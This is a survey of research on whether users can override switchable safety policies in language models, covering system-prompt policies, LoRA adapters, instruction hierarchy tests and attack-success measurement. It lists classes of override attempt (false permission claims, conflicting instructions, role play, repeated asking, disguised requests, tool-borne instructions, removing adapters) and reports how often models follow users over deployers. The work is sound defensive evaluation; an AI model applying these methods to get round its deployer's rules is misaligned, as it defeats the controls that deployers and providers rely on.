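# Whether users can override safety policies attached to a language model by prompts, adapters or settings

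## Switchable safety policies and who can change them

A safety policy for a language model is a written set of rules about which requests the model should decline and how it should treat sensitive ones. A model learns some of these rules in training, and they apply to everyone who uses it. Other rules are switchable, meaning that the company that runs the model, or a business that builds on it, can turn them on for some users and off for others without retraining the model. The set of rules that applies to one user or group is called a policy subset. An override occurs when someone without permission to change the policy gets the model to do something the active policy subset forbids.

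The provider runs the model, the deployer builds a product on it and sets that product's rules, and the end user types into the product. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A programmer who calls a model for private use is both deployer and end user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's public rulebook for model behaviour, sorts rules by who may change them. Neither developers nor users may override the hard rules, most of which prohibit helping with catastrophic or physical harm. Defaults apply unless a developer or user asks for something else. A deployer on such a platform can change only the rules that the provider has left open.

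### Why one model per group does not work

Local law and age are two reasons to want different rules for different people. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's laws and language, including a pilot for students in Estonia, and lists red lines, such as mass surveillance, that no local version may cross. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra limits on content such as gore and romantic role play, and removes them once an outside firm has confirmed that the user is an adult.

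Safety needs also differ by profession. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a virus isolate, which is worrying from a layperson but routine from a vaccine researcher. The differences are most obvious between products. A homework helper for children and an editing tool for crime novelists can run on the same model, but their owners will want different policies on violence.

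The direct solution is to train a separate model for each group. But each rule can be on or off, so n rules allow 2^n policy subsets. Ten rules give 1,024 models, and twenty give more than a million. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) say that separate training requires 2^n models and 2^n times the training data, and that rare combinations may have too few examples to train on. They instead train a second network to generate weights for whichever rules are active. In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) lock paid features such as mathematics or coding for individual customers. They count 2^N − 1 models for N features, presumably because the provider already has the model with nothing locked.

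These figures are upper limits, because a provider needs only the subsets that its customers use. Separate models are practical for a handful of groups. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), for example, describes a more permissive model for one small tier of vetted security specialists. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of combinations. Thirty countries, two age bands and five professions make 300, and changing a single rule would mean retraining every model that follows it.

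### Where a rule can sit

Providers therefore keep one model and attach the rules from outside. The simplest place is the system prompt, the text that a deployer puts before the conversation to set the model's rules and task. The model reads those rules and the user's message as one stream of text, but it is trained to give system and developer instructions precedence over user messages. This trained precedence is called the instruction hierarchy. Controllable Safety Alignment, for instance, trains a model to obey whatever safety rules the prompt contains. Long prompts require more computation. In Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, queries averaged about 2,082 tokens (word fragments) with the policies in the prompt, against 577 with the policies in added weights.

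A guard model is a separate model that checks requests or answers against a written policy and blocks those that fail. Serving settings are records on the provider's platform that determine which prompt, weights or guard model a request gets. Examples include an account's age category and its approval for a programme. Another is the policy mask, a row of ones and zeros on the server that sets which rules are active when a network like Pathmanathan and Huang's generates weights.

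Those added weights are an adapter, and nearly all the adapters in this field follow a design from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the weight matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the table. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

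W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. A 1,000 by 1,000 W holds a million numbers. At rank 4, B and A hold 4,000 numbers each, so the correction takes 8,000, less than one per cent of the original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred versions then took about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Adapters can also be merged by adding them together, as W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ and so on, so n adapters can replace 2^n models, provided that the adapters do not interfere with one another.

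Since W never changes, subtracting BA restores the original model exactly, including any safety training it had. That earlier training can hide the effect of switching a policy on or off. When Pathmanathan and Huang turned off the policy on violence, the model still gave mostly safe answers in that category, which they attribute to refusals the base model had already learned. The base model's training also determines what a user gains by removing an adapter. The adapters used by He and colleagues add refusals, so a customer who removed one would gain a feature. Tan and colleagues use adapters that remove refusals for approved professionals, so a user who removed one would only meet more refusals.

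### Four levels of access

Whether a person can change or bypass a policy depends on what they can access. Most cases fall into four levels of access, each broader than the last.

| Access | System prompt | Adapter | Guard model | Serving settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing text only | Can argue with it | Can look for wording it fails on | Can look for wording it fails on | Mostly out of reach |
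| Setting request options | Can write it or leave it out | Can select one, if the server allows | Can relax it, if the platform offers that | Can change whatever the server does not check |
| Choosing or adding adapters | No further reach | Can replace it or add another | No further reach | No further reach |
| Holding the weights | Can delete it | Can detach it | Can run the model without it | None apply |

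Most end users can only send text, which cannot detach an adapter or change a policy mask because neither is part of the conversation. Tan and colleagues base their design on this separation. The provider keeps the adapters on its servers and loads them according to the permissions it has verified, and users receive only the model's answers. Text can still affect how well an attached rule works, and in some systems it can slightly influence the settings too. For example, ChatGPT's age prediction draws on the general topics a person discusses.

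The deployer, whose software calls the model through a programming interface, usually controls request options. The safety of an option depends on how well the system checks who may use it. OpenAI's security programme Daybreak offers approved organisations a setting for fewer refusals. OpenAI ignores the setting for organisations without approval, and requests that omit it get the standard safeguards. The open-source serving program vLLM is more permissive by design, since a request can select an adapter by naming it in the field that normally names the model. If the adapter carries the safety policy, a deployer who lets end users fill in that field also lets them choose the policy.

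vLLM can also load new adapters while it runs, but its documentation warns that this carries security risks and belongs only in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Someone who has the model's weights can change adapters without permission from a server's operator. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide to a widely used software library, lists loading, switching and deleting adapters among the ordinary operations. Further training can even undo rules in the weights themselves. He et al. cite earlier studies that reactivated locked features this way, and rule it out for their own customers only because those customers never have the model itself.

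### Classes of override attempt

The published attacks fall into eight broad classes. The first five need nothing but text.

- False claims of permission: the user asserts an age, a profession or an approval that would unlock the behaviour if it were real.
- Conflicting instructions: the user's message tells the model to drop or replace the rules that the deployer set.
- Role play: the user places the forbidden request inside a fiction or gives the model a character to act.
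- Long or repeated conversations: the user spreads a request over many turns, or asks again and again until one answer gets through.
- Machine-optimised text: a program searches for wording that makes a refusal less likely.
- Shared credentials: a person without permission uses the password, token or account of someone who has it.
- Omitted settings: a request leaves out the option that would have switched on the stricter policy, and the server falls back on a looser one.
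- Added weights: a customer attaches or trains extra weights that weaken the refusals on which the policy depends.

An attack from any of these classes may be adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts it to the particular defence using feedback from the defended system or a copy of it. He and colleagues treat an adaptive attacker with an exact copy as the hardest case among prompt-based attacks. A test that uses only fixed, ready-made attacks is much easier for a defence to pass.

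### Telling an override from a weak rule

A user has overridden a safety policy only if the policy is active, works on plain requests, and fails because of something the user did. A forbidden answer alone does not prove this. The deployer may have switched the policy off, in which case less cautious answers are intended, or the policy may be on but unreliable. In Pathmanathan and Huang's main test set, with every policy active and no attack added to the requests, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 97.6% of harmful requests safely, and one with 1.5 billion answered 90.1% safely. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

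A baseline of plain requests is needed to tell whether an attack overrode a safety policy or the policy was already failing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models with 50 unaltered harmful requests. When a separate language model judged the answers, Vicuna-7B complied with 24% of the requests, and Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B with none. A trained classifier put Vicuna's rate at only 4%. With the language model as judge, two of the study's automated attacks reached 34% on Vicuna, ten percentage points above its baseline.

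Users can sometimes get past a refusal by repeating the same request. When Nguyen and colleagues put each request to Llama 2 a hundred times without changing it, the language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, although a single try had produced none. Some of the hundred answers were incoherent or off the subject, and the model dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism is general, however, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. A refusal that is only very likely will eventually fail if the user keeps asking.

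### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of requests of a given kind that the model declines. Tan and colleagues want it to be low in the field a professional is cleared for and high everywhere else. When they relaxed chemical security on Llama 3.1-8B, the refusal rate there fell from 96.4% to 7.2%, while the rate for cybersecurity stayed near 98%. The rate for biosecurity, which they had not meant to relax, also fell, from 93.3% to 75.2%. An average over the three fields would not show that the intended change worked or that it also affected biosecurity.

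The attack success rate is the share of override attempts that get the forbidden behaviour, as judged by the study's own test. Many studies allow several tries at each request and count a request as a success if any try works:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful try ÷ all requests

An attack's chance of succeeding at least once depends heavily on the number of tries. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − 0.99^K, or about 60% for 90 tries, even though the attack itself is no better. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken ignoring such differences when comparing attacks to comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year rate under another.

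The choice of judge affects the measured success rate as much. Keyword scoring counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data and got a success rate of 96.0%. With a language model as the judge, the rate for the same attack was 2.7%. This judge gives any refusal a zero and rates other answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are. It then rescales the average to run from 0 to 1 and counts a score above 0.5 as a success. Much of the gap arose because some answers merely translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 answers from Vicuna that the researchers inspected.

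Keyword scoring can also err in the other direction. For persuasive rewordings on Vicuna, it gave 92% while the language-model judge gave 100%, probably because some answers contained a phrase from the list but still complied. The language-model judge may also err, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to check it against.

Switchable policies make it even harder to choose a judge. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion for success from the judge used to approximate it. When a company's policy defines the forbidden behaviour, the criterion is whether an expert would find a breach of that policy. Most automated judges check for general harmfulness instead, so they will pass an accurate answer about medication doses even in a children's app whose owner has forbidden the subject.

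## Writing a safety policy into the system prompt

A deployer can change the policy in a system prompt by editing a paragraph, without any training. But the policy works only as well as the model follows it, and models make mistakes with written policies even when nobody is attacking them.

### How the policy text reaches the model

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the process for a programming model from the company behind the Grok chatbot.

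1. xAI writes its safety policy as a block of text, which tells the model to decline requests that show a clear intent to commit certain serious crimes.
2. Its servers put this text at the start of every conversation.
3. If a customer supplies a system message, the servers add it after xAI's text. The customer can use it to tighten the rules, for example by forbidding adult content.
4. The end user's message follows, and the model generates its answer from the whole text.

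The policy text makes some answers more likely than others but does not block any by itself, and training determines how strong its effect is. xAI trained the model on examples in which the safety policy outranks the customer's system message, which outranks the user. The examples included the same fixed policy text that customers' conversations now start with. According to xAI, including the text reduced the training needed, and the model invented policies less often while reasoning. Separate filters reject a few narrow classes of request, such as technical questions about biological weapons.

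xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that putting the refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" the rate at which the model answers harmful requests. Grok 4 reasons through the policy before it answers, and xAI says that this also makes it more precise, so that it refuses only requests with clear harmful intent. With all safeguards in place, the share of harmful requests that it answered rounded to zero. But xAI gives no figure for the model without the policy, and no refusal rate for harmless requests. The card therefore does not show how much the prompt contributed, or whether precision improved.

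### Controllable Safety Alignment

xAI's customers can add restrictions but cannot relax the policy. A game studio that needs violent scenes has the opposite problem, because it wants content that a standard model may refuse. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, designed a framework for such cases. The deployer writes a safety config, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce. Their example for a games company permits fights with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs.

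Only authorised people, such as an organisation's safety experts, may submit a config. The provider reviews it, changes it if necessary and puts it at the start of the system prompt. The organisation then gets its own access point to the model with the approved config in place. End users have no direct access to the controllable model, because anyone who could write its config could permit whatever they liked.

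This arrangement prevents end users from editing the safety config, but they can still send messages that contradict it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that risk and call their models robust based on four general safety tests. They ran those tests with a generic one-line system prompt instead of a safety config, so the results do not show whether a user could persuade the model to ignore a config.

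To measure how well a model follows its config, the researchers give each answer two marks. The first, h, is its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The second, f, is +1 if the answer complies with the config and −1 if it does not. The CoSA-Score adds up the products, and the published figures are averages per request:

CoSA-Score = sum of (h × f) ÷ number of requests

Suppose a model gives one fully helpful answer that the config allows, one refusal, and one forbidden answer with a helpfulness of 0.8. The products are 1, 0 and −0.8, so the score is about 0.07. A plain refusal scores 0 even when it is correct, so the highest achievable score is below 1 on most tests. The score can also hide violations. A model that answers 40% of requests perfectly and refuses the rest scores 0.4, but so does a model that answers 50% perfectly, gives fully helpful forbidden answers to another 10%, and refuses the rest.

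The framework's hand-written test, CoSApien, has five scenarios with 40 requests each. The scenarios include the games company, a public prosecutor and a book publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions. Some requests are fully allowed under the config, some are fully disallowed, and 21 of the 200 are partly allowed. For those 21, the model should fulfil the allowed part and leave out the rest. A larger, automatically generated test has eight configs and 3,200 requests.

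Putting the config in the system prompt lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the larger test from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five worked examples lowered it further, to 0.222. Zhang and colleagues believed this model already had instruction-hierarchy training, and concluded that such training alone does not teach a model to follow a detailed config. With the larger GPT-4o, on configs of the kinds used in training, adding examples cut helpful, permitted answers from 32.8% to 28.9%, while forbidden answers barely changed, from 0.8% to 0.7%.

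The researchers therefore trained models to follow configs, with a method called CoSAlign. They defined eight categories of risk, each of which could be permitted or forbidden, and used ten templates to turn the 256 possible combinations into 2,560 configs. An automated judge gave each candidate answer penalty points: 0.1 for each permitted risk it contained, 1 for failing to address the request, and 3 for each forbidden risk. So an answer with one permitted risk ranks above a refusal, which ranks above any answer with a forbidden risk. The model learned from about 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

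| Llama 3.1-8B Instruct | CoSA-Score | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| Config and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Config after CoSAlign training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| The same, on risk categories held out of training | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Compared with the best prompt, training nearly doubled the share of helpful, permitted answers but also nearly tripled the share of forbidden ones. On CoSApien, where a human graded the answers, 77.0% were helpful and permitted and 8.0% were helpful but forbidden.

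Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) later found that guidelines written to be stricter did not always lead a safety classifier to flag more content. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, they built a model that reads a safety config and scores answers against it, so that other models can learn from the scores. For this they needed pairs of guidelines in which one was stricter than the other, and they had a language model write them. They kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that the stricter version flagged more than 95% of what the looser one flagged. When they inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% were in the intended order. A deployer who rewords a rule to make it stricter should therefore check that the model's behaviour changes as intended.

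### Requests that fall under several rules

Real system prompts contain many rules, and a single request can fall under several of them. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who mentions diabetes while asking about lunch options. One company rule permits describing products, and another prohibits giving personal medical advice. The correct answer describes the food without giving medical advice.

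The researchers generated 30 fictional companies with about 29 rules each, and put each company's full list in the system prompt. They then wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules, and noted what each answer should include and avoid. For five models, they also tested the same rules one at a time. Error rates were 2.4% to 4.2% for single rules and 15.9% to 49.3% for the combined requests. Of the nine models in the study, GPT-5.5 made the fewest errors on combined requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 made the most. Most models had particular trouble with rules that set a condition, such as checking something before releasing information, and often released the information before checking.

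Not all of these errors are safety failures, because an error can mean leaving out permitted content as well as including forbidden content. Liu and colleagues also designed the requests to expose mistakes. When they had a language model write test requests from the list of rules alone, the error rate on two models was 4.0%, compared with 31.9% using their full method. However, the automated judge missed about 30% of the errors that human markers found and rarely reported false ones, so the reported rates are probably too low for the requests tested.

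In 1,000 hand-labelled exchanges with deployed chatbots, 47.6% of requests involved more than one rule, and errors were about three times as common in those requests as in the rest. A test of override attempts should therefore include ordinary multi-rule requests in its baseline.

### Willingness to refuse and ability to tell requests apart

If a new system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals.

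The method needs two rates. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and higher rates give higher values. Two measures follow:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) ÷ 2

A higher d' means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model is more willing to refuse. Consider two made-up system prompts:

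| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1.64 | −0.92 | 2.56 | −0.36 |

Prompt B stops half of the harmful requests that got past Prompt A, but it also raises the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 18%. The model refuses more readily, but d', which measures how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, has not changed. In a product where 99% of requests are harmless, switching from Prompt A to Prompt B would result in 50 fewer harmful answers and 7,920 more mistaken refusals per 100,000 requests.

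Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with system prompts from eight families. Each family prioritized one behavior, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. They wrote prompts for each family at three levels of clarity: a vague statement, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions with a fallback for uncertain cases. Three wordings at each level made 72 prompts in total. Ten of the models, all open-weight, received the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt.

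The prompts mainly changed the models' willingness to refuse (c), and had less effect on their sensitivity (d'). After allowing for the other factors, the prompt family accounted for about 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% in d'. Clarity accounted for 19% in c and 1% in d', and its effect on d' was not statistically significant. The choice of model accounted for 91% of the variation in d'. All 13 models were more willing to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts.

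Moving from vague prompts to explicit ones with a fallback lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d' stayed close to 2.4. A model with those averages would refuse about 80% of harmful requests instead of 75%, and about 6% of harmless ones instead of 5%. The extra detail had a modest effect, mostly making refusals more common.

There is much less evidence for the strongest models. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. They compared all 13 models on a shared set of 28 requests and again found a larger effect on c than on d'. But only eight of those requests were harmful, so a different answer to one of them changes a model's uncorrected hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main finding rests on the ten open models, which showed the same pattern when analysed alone.

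The scoring may also hide some improvement because it counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse a harmful request. Prompts that asked for clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, which could lower d' without making the answers less safe. The automated labels are also uncertain, since a human rater agreed with only 72 of the 105 they checked.

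These results are in tension with xAI's claim that a written policy makes refusals more precise, although xAI trained its coding model with the policy text in place, which may help. The results are less informative about safety configs, because a config changes which requests are forbidden, while Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts set general priorities and the same requests counted as harmful throughout.

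### A fixed policy above the deployer's

If a system prompt can permit more than the default, the provider needs a way to stop deployers from overriding some rules. Zhang and colleagues rely on reviewing each config. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead train a fixed global policy into the model's weights, in a system called PACT. The global policy covers critical risks such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. Deployers can add their own policies in the prompt, with new risk categories and an action for each: comply, guide the user towards something safer, or refuse.

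PACT applies the policies in a fixed order. The model first writes out whether the request falls under the global policy. If it does, the model guides or refuses, and ignores the deployer's policy. Otherwise, it checks the request against the deployer's categories and takes the action listed for the matching category. A deployer cannot override the global policy by setting a global risk to "comply", because the training data include examples in which the model refuses despite that setting.

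Si and colleagues call the global policy non-overridable, but they enforce it only through training. The model itself classifies the request and writes the steps that lead to its answer. If it misclassifies a dangerous request as harmless, it then applies the deployer's policy, which may permit the request.

In tests, the global policy usually took precedence over the deployer's. When the deployer's policy allowed a request that triggered the global policy, PACT answered safely in 99.4% of cases on the researchers' own test of 5,361 requests, but in only 83.3% on CoSApien. Roughly 7% of test requests triggered the global policy. At that rate, the CoSApien figure is based on about a dozen requests, so two or three different answers would change it a great deal. An earlier model from the same group, with one fixed mode of behaviour, scored 100% on the CoSApien requests.

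PACT's main advantage was in following permissions. On the researchers' own test, when the deployer's policy was to comply and no global risk was present, PACT's CoSA-Score was 0.885, compared with 0.541 for the next-best model. When the policy was to guide the user elsewhere, PACT scored 0.228, below the 0.309 of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The written steps make answers take longer to generate, but PACT needed them for unfamiliar policies. Without them, its average score on this test fell from 0.557 to 0.234.

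Si and colleagues also tested the global policy alone on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. PACT answered safely 87.6% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the model it was built from and 98.8% for gpt-oss-120b. The requests were ready-made, and none targeted PACT's classification step. The researchers warn that an attacker could add text that biases the label or insert false reasoning steps, and they leave systematic tests of such attacks to future work.

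## When a user's message contradicts the system prompt

The simplest way to try to override a policy in the system prompt is to ask for what it forbids. For example, a deployer might instruct the model in a children's app to avoid violent stories, and a child might ask for one. If the model gives the two instructions equal weight, the child can override the policy just by asking.

### A rank that the model learns

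The model reads the system prompt and the user's message as a single stream of text, with markers showing where one ends and the other begins. It runs the same calculation over all of the text, so the markers matter only because training rewarded answers that gave the system prompt priority. This learned priority can fail when a conflict is unlike the training examples.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations in which instructions of different rank conflicted, and trained a model to follow the higher-ranked one. From highest to lowest, the usual order is now the system prompt, the user's message, earlier conversation, and the output of tools such as web search.

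This ranking of instructions is hard to learn partly because the same text can be an instruction in one conversation and information in another. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email that asks when a company's next product will come out. The email is information to report if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it becomes a request if the user wants the model to reply to the emails, and that request may conflict with a system rule against sharing company plans.

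A message's authority depends on the channel it arrives through, not on what it claims about itself, so a user who claims to be an administrator still has only a user's authority. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies the same rule to tools. If the system prompt tells the model to obey an authenticated permission checker, the checker's decisions carry the system prompt's authority, but a document that merely claims to contain such a decision does not.

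The tests below all concern rules that the system prompt states outright, not defaults that a user is free to change.

### Opposite formatting rules

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested a very simple kind of conflict. The system message gave one formatting rule, such as answering in English. The user message gave a writing task and the opposite rule, such as answering in French. A program could check which rule the answer followed. The researchers combined 100 tasks with six pairs of rules, on matters such as language, capital letters and length. They put each rule in the system message half the time, which made 1,200 test cases.

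| Model | Follows the rule when nothing contradicts it | Follows the system's rule in a conflict | The same, when the system prompt says always to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

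Some answers followed neither rule. Among those that followed exactly one, GPT-4o-mini followed the system prompt's rule in 47.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23.6% and Qwen in 14.4%. A model that always followed the same rule, wherever it appeared, would score 50%, because each rule appeared equally often in the system prompt and in the user's message. Claude and Qwen therefore favoured the user's rule, possibly because it came last and was next to the task.

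All six models also had biases of their own, towards lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and leaving keywords out. They are therefore less likely to follow a deployer's rule that conflicts with one of these biases. Most answers did not mention the contradiction; the share that did ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama 70B. When GPT-4o mentioned it, it followed the user's rule in only 0.7% of cases, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training.

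They then tested whether ordinary social rank influences a model more than the system and user roles do. They put both rules in the user's message and attributed them to sources of unequal authority: a chief executive and an intern, a scientific journal and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and the minority. All three models tested followed the more authoritative source more often than they had followed the system prompt, and the researchers conclude that social cues learned from ordinary text outweigh the trained roles.

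The evidence for that is uneven. A model that ignores the labels would again score 50%. Expert consensus scored higher in every case, at 62.0% to 77.8%. But Qwen sided with the chief executive only 54.0% of the time, and Claude only 32.4%, so Claude sided with the intern more often. No test set a user's claim of authority against a rule in the system prompt, so the results do not measure how well a false claim of permission would work.

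### Newer models

Those models date from 2024, and later ones do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested 32 model configurations five times each on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user. The rules covered format, permitted topics, accuracy, disclosure of data, and which tools the model could call and how. Most of the forbidden behaviour was harmless in itself, so that refusals learned in general safety training would not inflate the scores.

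The table shows the share of conflicts in which the model followed the system prompt's rule. Models marked "reasoning" write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | All rules | Topics and stance | Disclosure | Which tools to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 81.1% |
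| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 98.9% | 68.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 89.0% | 80.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 95.4% | 70.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 72.6% | 56.0% | 41.3% |
| Mean of 32 | 84.6% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 71.0% |

When the user's message didn't conflict with the system prompt, the models passed an average of 96.6% of comparable tests. Qwen 3 passed 94.8%, so most of its failures came from the user's contradiction rather than a general inability to follow the rule. Topic restrictions, the category closest to a typical content policy, held best, while a ban on all tool calls held worst, at 53.2%.

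GPT-4o followed the system prompt's rule far more often in the HiddenLayer test than in Geng and colleagues' formatting study. The two tests pose different conflicts and score them differently. A refusal can satisfy a prohibition in the HiddenLayer test, while Geng and colleagues required an answer that had 300 words or was in French.

Users were slightly more likely to get the model to break a rule by asking indirectly. Compliance with the rule averaged 85.8% when the user openly asked the model to break it and 83.1% when the request looked like an ordinary task that required breaking it. For Grok 4.20 with reasoning, compliance fell from 96.3% to 86.3%.

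The wording of the system prompt made a bigger difference. McCauley and colleagues ran 99 conflicts at every level of strictness. When the prompt stated the rule plainly, models followed it 78.3% of the time on average. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised the average to 93.2%, and raised Qwen 3 from 33.1% to 70.6%. When the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average fell to 85.0%. Answers that kept the rule but phrased the refusal differently counted as failures, so the drop does not show that more users overrode the rule.

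A model that scores well at resisting users can still follow conflicting instructions that arrive through tools. In a separate set of tests, the user's request was innocent, but a web page, email or file contained an instruction that conflicted with it. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored every such instruction. Grok 4.20 with reasoning, which scored 92.7% against users, resisted 61.2% of the instructions, and Qwen 3 resisted 5.4%.

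Each of these conflicts was fixed in advance and involved a single user message, so GPT-5.4's 1.7% failure rate does not cover users who keep trying or change their approach.

### Keeping an assistant on its subject

Many deployers want to limit an assistant to certain tasks or subjects, which is broader than banning particular content. A bank's assistant, for example, should discuss banking and decline other requests. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 such assistants, including one that schedules medical appointments and one that handles staff questions. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not answer, gave a standard reply for requests outside its scope, and told it how to resist attempts to change its instructions.

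Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it. A language model then rewrote the off-topic questions so that each looked like part of the assistant's job while still asking for the same answer. These are the English results:

| Model | Accepts questions in scope | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
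| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A model that refuses plain questions can still answer the same questions when they are reworded. Qwen-3 refused 99.3% of the plain questions but answered about seven in ten of the disguised versions. Mistral did better, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. The rewording drew on each assistant's policy but used no feedback from the model being tested, so these attacks were weaker than adaptive ones.

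A medical scheduling assistant does no harm by answering an arithmetic question, but Lei and colleagues argue that this is a warning, because an assistant that cannot recognise an obviously off-topic request is unlikely to apply a subtle policy. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a model may well follow a rule about self-harm more reliably than a rule about fractions. The harmless questions do measure well how much the system prompt achieves on its own, since general safety training does not teach a model to refuse arithmetic.

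A model that has answered one out-of-scope question is also more likely to answer another. In a follow-up with the staff assistant, each model first answered a disguised question it was known to accept, then received another question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%, and Mistral's from 92.9% to 29.2%. The earlier answer stays in the conversation as an example of the assistant going outside its scope.

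It is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps models follow the system prompt. In the HiddenLayer test, Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt's rule in 71.7% of conflicts without reasoning and 92.7% with it. In OffTopicEval, reasoning lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's refusal rate for disguised questions from 17.5% to 3.9% but raised the 30-billion-parameter model's from 24.0% to 93.1%. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning can lead a model to accept a disguised request, but the 30-billion-parameter model's results show that it can also help a model recognize one.

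### Three places where a model can fail

A reasoning model's written steps offer some evidence about what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh divide the work of obeying the hierarchy into three stages, and assign each failure to the stage at which it first appears:

1. Identification: the model must notice the relevant instructions and where they came from.
2. Resolution: it must recognise that they conflict and let the higher-ranked one win.
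3. Realisation: its answer must carry out that decision.

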